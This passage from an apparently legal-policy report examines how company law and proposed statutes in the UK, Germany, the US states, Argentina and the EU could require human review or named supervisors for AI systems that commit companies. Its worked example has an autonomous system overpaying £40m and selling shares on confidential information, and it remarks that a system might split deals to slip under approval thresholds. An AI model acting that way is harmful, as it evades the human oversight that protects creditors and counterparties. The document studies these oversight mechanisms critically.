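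Section 251(3) gives corporate groups a further protection. A parent company is not a shadow director of its subsidiary, for the purposes of the general duties, merely because the subsidiary's directors follow its instructions. A parent could therefore require all its subsidiaries to follow the same AI system without taking on those duties for that reason alone.

### The £40m purchase under English and German law

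In the worked case, the English company complies with section 155 because all three of its directors are human. The AI system acts under a mandate and holds no office in the company.

The mandate itself is open to challenge. If the company uses the *Model Articles*, a court could read the words "person or committee" in the delegation article literally and find that the directors had breached section 171, which requires them to follow the company's constitution. Or it could decide that the system was only a tool for carrying out the directors' own decision to buy businesses. The directors would find it harder to show that they complied with section 173, because none of them exercised any judgment about this business or its price. But these rules did not require a human to approve a £40m purchase, and different articles might have authorised the whole arrangement.

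Nobody outside the board was giving instructions, so there is no shadow director to sue. The system cannot be a de facto director because it is not a person, so the possible defendants are the same as before.

If the company were a German stock corporation with the same figures and three human members on its management board, it would comply with section 76(3). But the purchase used two-thirds of the company's assets, and a decision of that size is very likely one of the core decisions that the board must make itself. If so, the board members breached their duty when they handed such decisions to the system, before it had bought anything. They would have breached it even if the business had been worth the full £40m, although the company would then have had no loss to claim for.

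Most of the 600 smaller commitments a day, however, probably count as conducting the business, so the board could delegate them if it supervised the system. Eight months without a review is a failure of supervision, but the original decision to delegate may have been lawful.

German law therefore makes it easier to show that the board did something wrong. Most of the creditors' £20m shortfall would probably remain, however, because the board members could not afford to cover it. There is also no extra defendant, because nobody else was running the company.

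### Is the title better protected than the work?

Present law seems to bar AI systems from being directors more firmly than from doing directors' work. This is clearly true in Delaware, where section 141(b) plainly excludes them from the board, while the limits on delegation depend on what counts as "direction" and who counts as a "person". Australia is similar, although its directors may have to answer for whatever the system does. Both barriers are weak in the UK, where an AI system's lack of legal personality is the only thing that prevents it from being a director, and a company's constitution can relax the duty of independent judgment.

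Germany is the main exception. On the prevailing view, German law requires board members to be human and, just as firmly, reserves the most important decisions for the management board. South African law is closer to German law than to Delaware law if Jacobsberg is right that directors must always apply their own minds.

A good objection to separating the title of director from the work is that a natural-person rule ensures a company has at least one human director, whose duties extend to work the board has handed to a machine. The rule therefore influences the work, but only through the threat of a claim for poor oversight, and such claims usually come after the money has been lost.

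Enforcement widens the difference, even in Germany. Companies register their directors, so an official can check an appointment when it is made or soon afterwards. No public register records whether a person or an AI system chose an acquisition, and a breach of section 76(1) may be discovered only when the company fails. A new ban on AI directors would add little in countries that already exclude them, and it would not have stopped the £40m purchase, because the system that made it was never a director.

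## Writing a prohibition

To stop purchases like the one in the worked case, a legislature needs to do more than bar AI systems from holding the title of director. It could bar them from a wider range of corporate posts, reserve a list of decisions for humans, or regulate how a company reaches its decisions. It must also decide what happens to a contract that breaks the rule, and that provision is harder to draft than the ban itself.

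### Banning AI from corporate posts

Several US state bills would bar AI systems from corporate posts outright. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in September 2025, covers any "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and would void an AI system's appointment to one. This is broader than the rules requiring directors to be natural persons.

The bill also prohibits an AI system from *serving* in such a role, which could cover a system with no title. Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, would probably count as a manager in Ohio. The ban is less certain to cover the acquisition system in the worked case, because the company would argue that the system was a tool for carrying out the directors' mandate. Even if the ban applied, the bill voids only the appointment and does not mention contracts the system has already signed.

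Critics have focused on the bill's definition of AI. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, reports that TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, thinks the definition could cover any "data-driven or rules-based software". Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who supports the bill's aims, says it would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation. This breadth does little harm to the ban on corporate posts, because companies don't appoint such tools to their boards. It matters more for the bill's supervision duties and liability rules, which use the same definition. Strohacker (2025), in the official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, also points out that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

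Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's House Bill 469, promised amendments, but the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity* lists only three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. Wisconsin's bill on the legal status of AI had one hearing and no recorded vote, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026).

Four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, but AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that these laws leave open whether a non-person can run a company. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited the appointment of robots as chief executives as a reason to act. Yet the Tennessee law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, only excludes AI from the meaning of "person"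 in the state code. It therefore bars an AI system from a corporate post only where another Tennessee law requires the holder to be a person.

More such laws may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The bill did not become law, but a legislator, Maynard, hopes to revive some of these ideas (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

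### Reserving decisions to humans

The Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* went beyond corporate posts. It would also have stopped companies from giving an AI system "final decision-making authority" over matters that require fiduciary judgment (the judgment of someone who manages other people's affairs), such as corporate governance, financial reporting and the approval of material transactions. The £40m purchase in the worked case, by a company with £60m of assets, is plainly material, so this wording comes much closer to covering it than Ohio's does. The Missouri General Assembly's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* kept to Ohio's wording on corporate posts.

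The Senate text still has two weaknesses. A company could argue that the system's authority was never "final", because the directors could withdraw the mandate at any time. A drafter can avoid this by making the test whether a human could have stopped the particular decision before it took effect. The text also voids only an "appointment", so it states no consequence for giving a system the forbidden authority without appointing it to a post.

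The Senate passed an amended version of its bill on 6 May 2026, and a House committee voted against it six days later, according to FastDemocracy. Neither the Senate bill nor the House bills became law.

A list of reserved decisions gives directors more certainty than Germany's unwritten core of leadership decisions, provided the list is specific. A finance director can check whether a purchase exceeds 10% of the company's assets, but a category like "matters requiring fiduciary judgment" is likely to lead to lawsuits. However, a specific list omits whatever its drafters did not foresee. For example, a ban on unreviewed acquisitions would not cover an AI system that fixed prices with competitors.

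### Regulating how a company decides

The best-known law on how decisions are made is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

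If any human involvement meant that a decision was not "solely" automated, a company could avoid the article by having an employee press a button. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked about the data behind this information, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

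The court applied three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. It held that calculating the score could itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the lender's later decision on the loan did not take the score outside Article 22.

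The judges also worried that the prohibition could be evaded. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it.

A legislature could adapt this test for boards. Unlike a ban on AI systems holding corporate posts, the test would cover VITAL's veto over investments, at least when the program's refusal was final.

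However, the test depends on evidence that boards rarely generate. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the SCHUFA result rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. Banks handle thousands of loan applications, so a court can see how often they follow the score. If a board buys two companies a year and follows the system's advice both times, that proves little. Frequent agreement may also mean the advice is good. Part of the court's reasoning also concerned the gap between two separate firms, which does not arise when a company runs its own system.

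Article 22 would not cover the £40m purchase, even if the company were in the EU. The article protects individuals against the risks of automated processing of their personal data, such as data about their health, finances or performance at work, but the purchase involved assessing a business. If the system had later dismissed that business's employees based on automated performance scores, Article 22 could have protected them. Even then, one of its main safeguards is a right to *obtain* human intervention, which a person may use only after the decision has taken effect.

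### What should happen to a decision that breaks the rule?

The legislature can make the decision void, fine the company, disqualify the directors from running companies, or make them pay. The table below applies each sanction to the worked case. It assumes that the sellers can repay the price, that a £5m fine ranks equally with the company's other debts, and that the three directors have £1m between them.

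| Sanction | Shortfall for the original creditors |
|---|---|
| The purchase is void and the sellers repay £40m | None |
| The company pays a £5m fine | £22.5m |
| The directors lose the right to run companies | £20m |
| The directors must cover the loss | £19m |

Fining an insolvent company makes its creditors worse off, because the state takes a share of what is left. A fine works better on a solvent company, where the shareholders bear it and have a reason to replace the board. Disqualification does not compensate anyone, but it deters directors who have no savings to lose.

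Nullity is the only sanction in the table that repairs the loss, and it does so at the sellers' expense. That may be fair to sellers who took advantage of the AI system's mistakes, but those who asked a high price and assumed a human board had agreed to it have a reasonable complaint, especially if they have already spent the money.

Company law usually protects outsiders who deal in good faith. For their benefit, section 40 of the UK Companies Act (*A company's capacity and related matters*) treats the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution. The official note to the *Companies Act 2006* explains that outsiders need not worry whether the company is acting within that constitution. So if the articles allowed delegation only to a "person or committee", that limit alone should not cost honest sellers their £40m.

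Section 40 deals with limits in a company's constitution and does not mention a statutory ban on autonomous decisions. Section 161 would not apply either. It keeps a director's acts valid when someone later discovers a defect in the appointment, but it covers the acts of a "person" acting as a director, and an AI system is not one. If the new statute did not state how a breach affects contracts, a court would have to decide. Courts can be strict about statutory conditions. In *Sprout Land Holdings Ltd*, an English judge insisted on complete compliance with the statute when a company appoints administrators, who manage it during insolvency.

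EU countries also protect outsiders. Section 40 of Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* gives the board, and anyone registered as authorised to bind the company, authority to exercise all the company's powers despite any limits in its constitution. An Irish ban would therefore need its own provision on outsiders.

Section 176 of India's Companies Act offers a compromise by keeping a director's acts valid until the company notices that the appointment was invalid. A similar rule for AI systems would protect contracts made before the company noticed a violation, but not later ones. However, it would give directors a reason not to look for violations, and a supplier has no way of knowing what the company has noticed.

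Full nullity would also let sellers who had sold a business too cheaply take it back if no human had approved the purchase. If the buyer alone could rely on the breach, it could keep its good purchases and cancel its bad ones. In the worked case, voiding every unreviewed commitment would put about 145,000 contracts in doubt. It is better to let most contracts stand and allow cancellation only against a party who could easily have found out that a human had to approve the deal.

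### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban can point to the creditors, who lost £20m on a purchase they had no vote on. Creditors take the same risk with human boards, and a bank can protect itself by charging more interest or restricting acquisitions in the loan contract. Small suppliers usually cannot, so the argument is sound for them but weaker for banks.

A ban also helps only if human reviewers stop some of the bad decisions. A competent director should notice if the system proposes to pay £40m for a business worth £5m. But human boards overpay too, and a director who reads only the system's own valuation may defer to it, as police in Durham often did with their risk tool.

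Next, supporters need to show that suing someone afterwards is not enough. Claggett told Evans that courts must be able to find "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". This is a good argument for making humans liable, but not for banning the decision. The Ohio bill covers liability in a separate section, which makes an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes. To justify the ban, supporters have to rely on cases, such as the worked case, in which liability compensates no one because the people at fault cannot pay.

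The remaining premise is that review costs less than the losses it prevents. This is easy to accept for acquisitions, which normally take weeks, so that a director's afternoon of review adds little time, but much harder to accept for 600 commitments a day. Freshfields suggests that in some sectors a board may soon breach its duties by *not* using AI, if it decides on inferior information as a result. A board could still meet such a duty under a ban on unreviewed decisions, because the system could find the target, value it and draft the contract.

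AI Frontiers and The Regulatory Review object that laws against AI personhood settle an open question too early. AI Frontiers adds that companies run by AI systems might soon provide evidence on whether legal incentives affect how such systems behave, and a ban on autonomous decisions would prevent some of that evidence from emerging. A legislature can address much of this objection by making the ban expire after, say, five years unless it votes to renew it. It can also require a human to read a contract without declaring that AI systems lack consciousness, as the Ohio and Missouri bills do. On balance, a ban is justified for a short list of large decisions but not for routine ones.

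### How a ban fails

The easiest way to get around a ban is to have a human sign without reading. If a system made 600 commitments a day and the law required approval of each, one reviewer working eight hours without a break would have 48 seconds for each. Since a signature doesn't show that the reviewer read anything, better evidence would be records of when they opened the documents, how long they spent, what questions they asked and how often they refused. A refusal rate of zero is suspicious over thousands of decisions, though it means little over three. With the company's agreement, a regulator could also insert a few obviously bad deals into the queue and count how many the reviewer approves.

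Thresholds encourage companies to split deals. If purchases above £6m need approval, a company can buy a £40m business in seven parts at about £5.7m each. An AI system told to buy quickly might find this method without any human suggesting it, so the law should apply the threshold to the combined value of linked transactions, whether or not anyone intended to avoid it. Splitting would appear in payment records as a cluster of deals just below the limit, particularly if they involve the same sellers or related companies. Comparing deal sizes before and after the law took effect would help distinguish companies evading the threshold from those that have always made purchases of that size.

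Companies may also avoid a ban by incorporating abroad, because the law of the place where a company is formed usually governs its internal affairs. An English group could form its parent company in a country without a ban and let an AI system there choose its acquisitions. The Ohio bill covers "any corporation", not just Ohio ones, but American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to these matters, so an Ohio court might not apply the ban to a Delaware company's board. A legislature can extend its rule to foreign companies that do most of their business in its territory, though enforcement is harder when the directors and records are elsewhere.

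How many companies would move is unclear. NetChoice's *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), testimony from a technology trade association, predicted that the bill would push investment to more predictable places. It gave no figures, and it objected to the liability provisions, not the ban on AI holding corporate posts. Company registers would provide better evidence. A legislator could check whether departures rose after the ban, and whether the companies that left still had their staff and customers in the country. Tax changes in the same period would complicate the comparison.

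Finally, a company may ignore the ban, because an outsider who receives a signed contract cannot see whether anyone read it. Breaches would come to light mainly when companies failed, so regulators might wrongly conclude that autonomous decisions usually end badly. Random inspections would give a fairer estimate of how many companies break the rule. Inspectors could compare payment times with approval records and look for contracts that the company accepted seconds after receiving the final draft. Protecting employees who report breaches would also help, since they may know, for example, that the director named on an approval was on holiday at the time.

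### A clause applied to the £40m purchase

The following draft tries to deal with these problems.

1. A company must not carry out a major decision until a human director has examined its terms, with the power and enough time to stop it, and has recorded their approval.
2. A major decision is a purchase, sale, loan or guarantee worth more than 10% of the company's assets in its latest filed accounts, a dividend, or the appointment or removal of a director or chief executive.
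3. Transactions with the same or connected parties within 12 months count as one.
4. A contract that breaches this rule still binds the company if the other party obtained a director's signed certificate of approval in good faith, or could not reasonably have known that the decision was a major one. Otherwise the company or its liquidator may cancel the contract within six months.
5. A court may disqualify a director who caused the breach or did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.
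6. The rule applies to companies formed here and to foreign companies that do most of their business here.

The draft does not define AI, which avoids disputes over whether software such as a spellchecker counts. It therefore also covers a human manager who buys a business without a director's approval. Some legislatures will see that as an advantage, and others will want to exempt human managers.

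Suppose the company's latest accounts show assets of £60m. The threshold would then be £6m, and the purchase would have needed a director's approval. If the company had complied, a director would have seen the price before the company paid. That might well have prevented the loss, but a director who trusted the system's valuation could have approved the deal anyway.

The company did not obey, so the outcome depends on the sellers. They could have looked up the accounts, seen that £40m was far above the threshold and asked for a certificate. If they did not ask for one, the liquidator can return the business and reclaim the price. The company would again have £60m, enough to pay its creditors in full and leave £15m for shareholders. If the sellers had spent most of the money and could repay only £10m, the company would have £30m and the creditors would be £15m short.

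If the sellers obtained a certificate in good faith, they keep the money, even if the director who signed it never opened the contract. Sellers therefore have a reason to ask for a certificate, which gives the ban some enforcement without an inspector. The creditors' shortfall stays at £20m, but the certificate at least identifies who should have read the terms, and that director may face disqualification.

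The draft would not have affected the sale of shares based on confidential information if that sale was worth less than £6m. It also would not affect the 600 smaller commitments a day, unless enough of them involved connected parties. The system could lose the same £35m through thousands of small purchases from unrelated sellers without needing a director's approval.

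## Naming a human who answers for the system

A ban on unreviewed decisions is practical for a few large transactions but not for 600 commitments a day. A legislature can instead let the system act and require the company to name a designated supervisor, a human who answers for what the system decides. The supervisor does not have to approve each decision in advance, so one person can be responsible for all 600.

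The statute then has to specify whom a company may name, what knowledge and powers that person needs, what they answer for, what defence they have, and what happens if the post is empty. A bill in Argentina, the UK's rules for senior managers in finance and the EU's AI Act each cover some of these points, but none covers all of them.

### The SIMOSO bill in Argentina

The most detailed text for companies is Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a bill in the lower house of Argentina's Congress that was public by June 2026. Deputy Marcela Marina Pagano offers it as an alternative to the government's company-law bill. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the government's bill originally required no responsible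 human, and that in August the government promised to add a responsible person or company. Pagano is SIMOSO's only signatory, which suggests it has little support, but drafters elsewhere will face the same choices and can learn from its wording.

Article 18 defines an automated company as one whose ordinary operation runs wholly or partly on algorithms or AI, without needing human employees for its daily tasks. Such a company has full legal personality and limited liability. The reference to employees makes the definition too narrow. Andon Market employs people to serve customers, and the company in the worked case could have hundreds of staff while its AI system buys businesses, so neither clearly qualifies. A better test would be whether the system has the power to commit the company without live human review, however many people work there.

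Under Article 19, using AI to run a company is presumed lawful unless a statute expressly forbids it. The presumption does not excuse anyone from liability for harm, or from data protection and consumer law. Even so, copying it would be risky in a country where the limits on delegation come from interpretation of the law. In Germany, for example, a company could cite it against the prevailing view that the management board must make core leadership decisions itself.

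Article 20 creates a voluntary register of critical AI systems. If a company registers its systems and keeps the entries up to date, its human supervisor is presumed to have acted diligently, though a claimant can rebut this with evidence. The presumption is generous because a register entry doesn't show whether anyone supervised the system. The company in the worked case could have registered its system on the first day and still ignored it for eight months.

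Article 21, the central provision, requires every automated company to have at least one human compliance officer domiciled in Argentina. The officer answers for the system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to the tax authorities, employees and consumers. The domicile requirement is sensible, since claimants and officials need someone they can find and bring before a local court. But Article 21 does not require the officer to know anything about AI, and it gives them no power to stop the system.

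The meaning of "answers for" is also unclear. It could mean dealing with the authorities on the company's behalf, or personally paying the company's tax and wage bills if it fails. Under the second reading, a careful person with savings would refuse the job or charge heavily for it, and those most willing to take it would be people with no assets to lose. Article 21 also doesn't state a defence. The presumption of diligence in Article 20 implies that diligence is a defence, but a drafter should say so directly.

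If the post stays empty for more than 30 calendar days, the company's limited liability is suspended for obligations that arise during the vacancy. The managers, and any shareholders who agreed to the vacancy or tolerated it, become personally liable for them. This severe penalty gives the people who control the company a strong reason to fill the post. A new appointment restores limited liability only for future obligations. The article's wording suggests that, once the deadline passes, the penalty also covers obligations from the first 30 days, but this is not clear. At 600 commitments a day, the answer could affect 18,000 contracts.

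Article 22 requires insurance against harm that the automated systems cause to third parties, but only for companies above a size or risk threshold that the government would set later. Article 23 requires records that allow an authority or court to audit and reconstruct "relevant" automated decisions, but it doesn't define "relevant" or set a retention period. If the company becomes insolvent, Article 49 provides that the insolvency proceedings can extend to the supervisor and the company's real owners.

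### Reasonable steps and the burden of proof

The UK has tried two rules on who must prove that a named person was diligent. Its Senior Managers Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* describes one post for whoever runs an area that no other approved manager covers. A company statute could create a similar post, so that every AI system has a supervisor even if the organisation chart omits the system.

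The regime's conduct rules require senior managers to delegate only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee how that person does the work, according to Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*. As in company law, the word "person" makes it doubtful whether the rule covers delegating to software. A statutory duty of responsibility also lets regulators act against a manager when the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in the manager's part of the business.

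Section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2016), as it stood on 7 March 2016, put the burden of proof under this duty on the manager. Once the regulator had shown a breach in the manager's area, the manager had to satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps to avoid it. Parliament reversed the burden the same year. Better Regulation reproduces the amendment, which requires the regulator to show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take".

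That can be difficult to show. CMS's *Investigations and enforcement* describes a case that predates the regime, in which a tribunal found compliance failings at the bank UBS but told the regulator to drop its action against a manager, Mr Pottage. The regulator had not proved that Pottage's own conduct was unreasonable. CMS adds that personal responsibility is easier to establish in small firms or where someone has been dishonest.

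Few cases under the regime itself have succeeded. In 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for not taking reasonable steps to control the business. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* counted this as only the third successful case in eight years against a senior manager under the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps. Later cases against Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor and Jes Staley concerned failures to disclose information, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*.

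The low number may mean that the rules deter bad management or that regulators find cases too hard to win. Either way, a legislature should not expect a regulator to pursue many supervisors. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has specialist enforcement staff, closed 36 enforcement cases of all kinds in 2025/26 and took action in 20 of them, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026). An ordinary company registrar would probably manage fewer.

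Reversing the burden of proof would make cases easier for claimants to win, and a supervisor is better placed than a creditor to know what supervision took place. But it would make some careful supervisors liable because they kept poor notes, and deter others from taking the post. A compromise is to leave the burden on the claimant and require the supervisor to keep a dated record of each review. If the record is missing, the court presumes that there was no review. This presumption is better than SIMOSO's because it depends on evidence of supervision.

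The UK is loosening its regime. Mondaq's *Streamlining senior manager accountability* reports that the government wants to require advance approval for fewer posts and plans to remove the statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities. The bill to amend the regime was before the House of Lords in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). A legislature writing a new rule should still require such a statement, because without one a supervisor and a board can each say the other was in charge.

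The UK is also more lenient than SIMOSO about empty posts. Its "12-week rule" lets someone fill in without approval when an absence is temporary or unforeseen. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) eased this rule, among others, in April 2026. Twelve weeks is reasonable at a bank, where other managers keep working. But a system making 600 commitments a day would make about 50,000 in that time with a stand-in or nobody in charge. It would be safer to require the company to name a deputy in advance, and to suspend the system's authority whenever neither person is available.

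### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI and Strategic Decisions* (Mozzarelli and Schneider, 2026) explains that the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The overseer must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on such output.

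Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support those people, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. SIMOSO's Article 21 contains no equivalent duties, so a drafter could combine the two articles. However, the AI Act places its duties on the maker and the company, and does not make the overseer personally answerable.

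Mozzarelli and Schneider note that Article 14 deals with the output of a decision process and hardly touches the process. The supplier's built-in controls and instructions also limit what a business can do. If the acquisition system has no function for pausing a payment, even a diligent supervisor cannot add one. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The user generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The wording of this requirement for live human review would adapt easily to acquisitions.

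Most board-level decisions fall outside these articles because the Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, does not include buying a competitor, setting strategy or paying a dividend. The list covers areas such as education, law enforcement, credit scoring of individuals and employment. Mozzarelli and Schneider note that it omits many business uses of AI. Employment decisions are the main exception among those a board makes. A system that chose a chief executive from a list of candidates would probably be high-risk, as Luna would be if it hired shop staff in the EU. A system that closed a factory might not be high-risk unless it also chose which workers to dismiss.

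According to The National Law Review, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 14 and 26 would not cover the £40m purchase on either date.

### Should a human take part in every strategic decision?

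Mozzarelli and Schneider want the law to require more than a supervisor with a stop button. They argue that strategic decisions are "incomplete", meaning that nobody can specify in advance everything that should count. Directors therefore need discretion to fill the gaps, and an algorithm should never be the only decision-maker. They also argue that placing a human at the end of the process is not enough, because that person may be overloaded and because the methods company law uses to govern people do not suit AI. They propose keeping humans "in command", with better-trained people, systems designed around how people work, and law that addresses how humans and machines decide together.

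Mozzarelli and Schneider report that the European Parliament suggested a similar rule, a general principle that AI should not decide alone, but that later versions of the Act omitted it.

The argument from incompleteness supports human control over a company's aims more clearly than human review of each deal. Human directors also decide with incomplete knowledge, and an AI system can be told to weigh considerations that nobody listed. But an AI system cannot lose its job or savings over a bad decision, and company law relies on such threats to keep directors careful. That is a good reason to hold a human responsible for strategic decisions, whether or not humans are better at making them.

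Jenil Jain makes a more modest proposal in Bar and Bench. Jain would let Indian boards appoint an AI system as a non-voting observer, paired with a named human director accountable for its mandate. Directors who relied on its analysis would have to show a reasonable understanding of its limitations and how it can fail. India's securities regulator holds the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, including one bought from a supplier, and Jain wants listed companies to follow the same rule.

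An observer makes no decisions, so Jain's scheme would suit Aiden Insight better than the system in the worked case. But choosing the supervisor from among the directors is a good idea. A director already owes duties to the company, can see its papers and can demand a board meeting. An employee would be supervising a system installed by people who can dismiss them. A director may have less time and technical knowledge than a specialist, though.

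### A supervisor with £0.5m

Suppose the company in the worked case had named a supervisor with £0.5m in assets who, like the directors, had not looked at the system for eight months.

Under a rule copied from SIMOSO's Article 21, the supervisor might not be liable for the purchase, because they answer for the system's lawful operation and overpaying for a business is not unlawful. The rule would apply more naturally to the sale of shares on confidential information, which was unlawful. The victims of that sale could at least identify a human, although their £1m loss is twice what the supervisor owns.

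A better rule would make supervisors answer for losses caused by their own careless supervision, whether or not the system acted lawfully. The liquidator would then have a claim, and eight months of inattention would be easy to prove. Causation would still be hard to prove, as it was with the directors, because the system could have paid for the business between two checks. If the claim succeeded, creditors would recover about a penny more for each pound owed.

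SIMOSO's penalty for a vacancy appears to offer much more, because it can make shareholders liable. Suppose nobody had held the post during the eight months, and £6m of the £45m of debts arose in that time. Creditors owed that £6m could pursue the directors, and any shareholders who had tolerated the vacancy, for whatever the company failed to pay. The other creditors would gain nothing, because the company already owed them money before the vacancy. The purchase created no lasting debt either, because the system paid in cash.

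The table compares these outcomes. Its last two rows assume that the shareholders knew about the vacancy and can afford to pay.

| Rule | Creditors' shortfall |
|---|---|
| Supervisor answers only for unlawful operation | £20m |
| Supervisor answers for careless supervision and pays £0.5m | £19.5m |
| Post empty: directors and shareholders answer for debts that arose during the vacancy | £17.3m |
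| Post empty: directors and shareholders answer for losses from decisions made during the vacancy | None |

The last row involves a small change to Article 21, so that it covers losses from decisions the system makes during a vacancy instead of obligations that arise during one. The change matters because an autonomous system can ruin existing creditors without borrowing anything. But the rule helps only while the post is empty. Once the company appoints someone with £0.5m, its shareholders regain their protection and the creditors are left with a much poorer defendant. Insurance under Article 22 might not pay for the creditors' losses, because the purchase harmed the company first and an insurer could argue that no third party suffered the kind of harm the policy covers.

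### The paid nominee

Shareholders who face unlimited liability when the post is empty have a strong reason to fill it with anyone. A nominee could act for 200 companies at £500 a year each and earn £100,000 a year without opening a log. The appointment would satisfy Article 21 as long as the nominee was human and lived in Argentina.

Argentina has dealt with a similar practice among shareholders. El Cronista's *El megadecreto prohibió las figuras del testaferro y el presta nombre* reports that a decree banned people from lending their names as shareholders and voided their acts in that role, such as voting at a meeting. Voiding the system's contracts would be a poor remedy for nominee supervisors, because it would hurt honest suppliers who could not have discovered that the supervisor was a sham.

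It is better to hold the people behind the nominee liable. The statute could provide that anyone who appoints or pays a supervisor, knowing that the supervisor does not do the work, is liable as if they held the post. Rules on shadow directors are not enough, because they apply only to people who give instructions, and a nominee who does nothing needs none. In the worked case, this clause would make any shareholder who had arranged the sham a defendant too, and that shareholder may have assets worth far more than £0.5m.

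A limit on how many companies one person may supervise would also help, if a public register recorded every appointment. An official would then need only a few minutes to find a nominee with 200 posts. SIMOSO would let the registrar audit up to 5% of the companies in its simplified regime each year. An audit could show whether the supervisor had ever logged in, but a nominee who logs in every morning without reading anything would be harder to catch.

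### The supervisor who cannot stop the system

Some supervisors will take the job seriously but lack the means to do it. They may not have the password that pauses payments, or may have to ask the finance director first. They may also know that the last person to block a deal lost their job. Holding these supervisors liable does not prevent losses, because they could not have acted differently.

The statute should therefore give the supervisor the power to stop any transaction and suspend the system without anyone's consent. It should bar the company from switching the system on until that power works in practice, which an auditor can test by having the supervisor halt a trial payment. The board could restart a transaction only by a recorded vote, and the directors would then answer for it. If the company never provided the means to intervene, the supervisor should have a complete defence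 and the directors should be liable instead.

A supervisor who risks their savings on every bad purchase and gains nothing from a good one will tend to block too much, while one who fears dismissal will block too little. The law can reduce both pressures by protecting supervisors from dismissal for honest interventions and by capping what they owe for carelessness, perhaps at two or three years' pay. The cap should not protect a supervisor who was dishonest. A cap makes it easier to recruit a competent person, and although it would reduce what creditors recover, in the worked case they lose at most £0.5m out of £20m.

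How much one person with full powers can usefully check still depends on how fast the system acts and what limits are placed on it.

### The supervisor blamed for other people's choices

A supervisor can have a working stop button and still be blamed for decisions made long before they arrived. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

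One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. The pilots did make mistakes, but the people who designed the cockpit and the training also contributed, and their role was harder to see.

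The same could easily happen in a company. Directors choose the AI system, write its mandate, and decide whether to set a price limit and how many hours the supervisor gets. UK experience suggests that responsibility is usually spread in this way. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*, which discusses the Wyelands case, observes that responsibility for problems with systems and controls is unlikely to rest with one senior manager. Unusually, the chief executive in that case had also done some of the work of the heads of risk and finance.

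The statute should require the company to record who selected the AI system, who approved its mandate and who set its limits, and should make each person liable for their own choice. It should also state that appointing a supervisor does not reduce the directors' own duties. Otherwise a board could use the appointment as a defence, and creditors would be worse off than with no supervisor.

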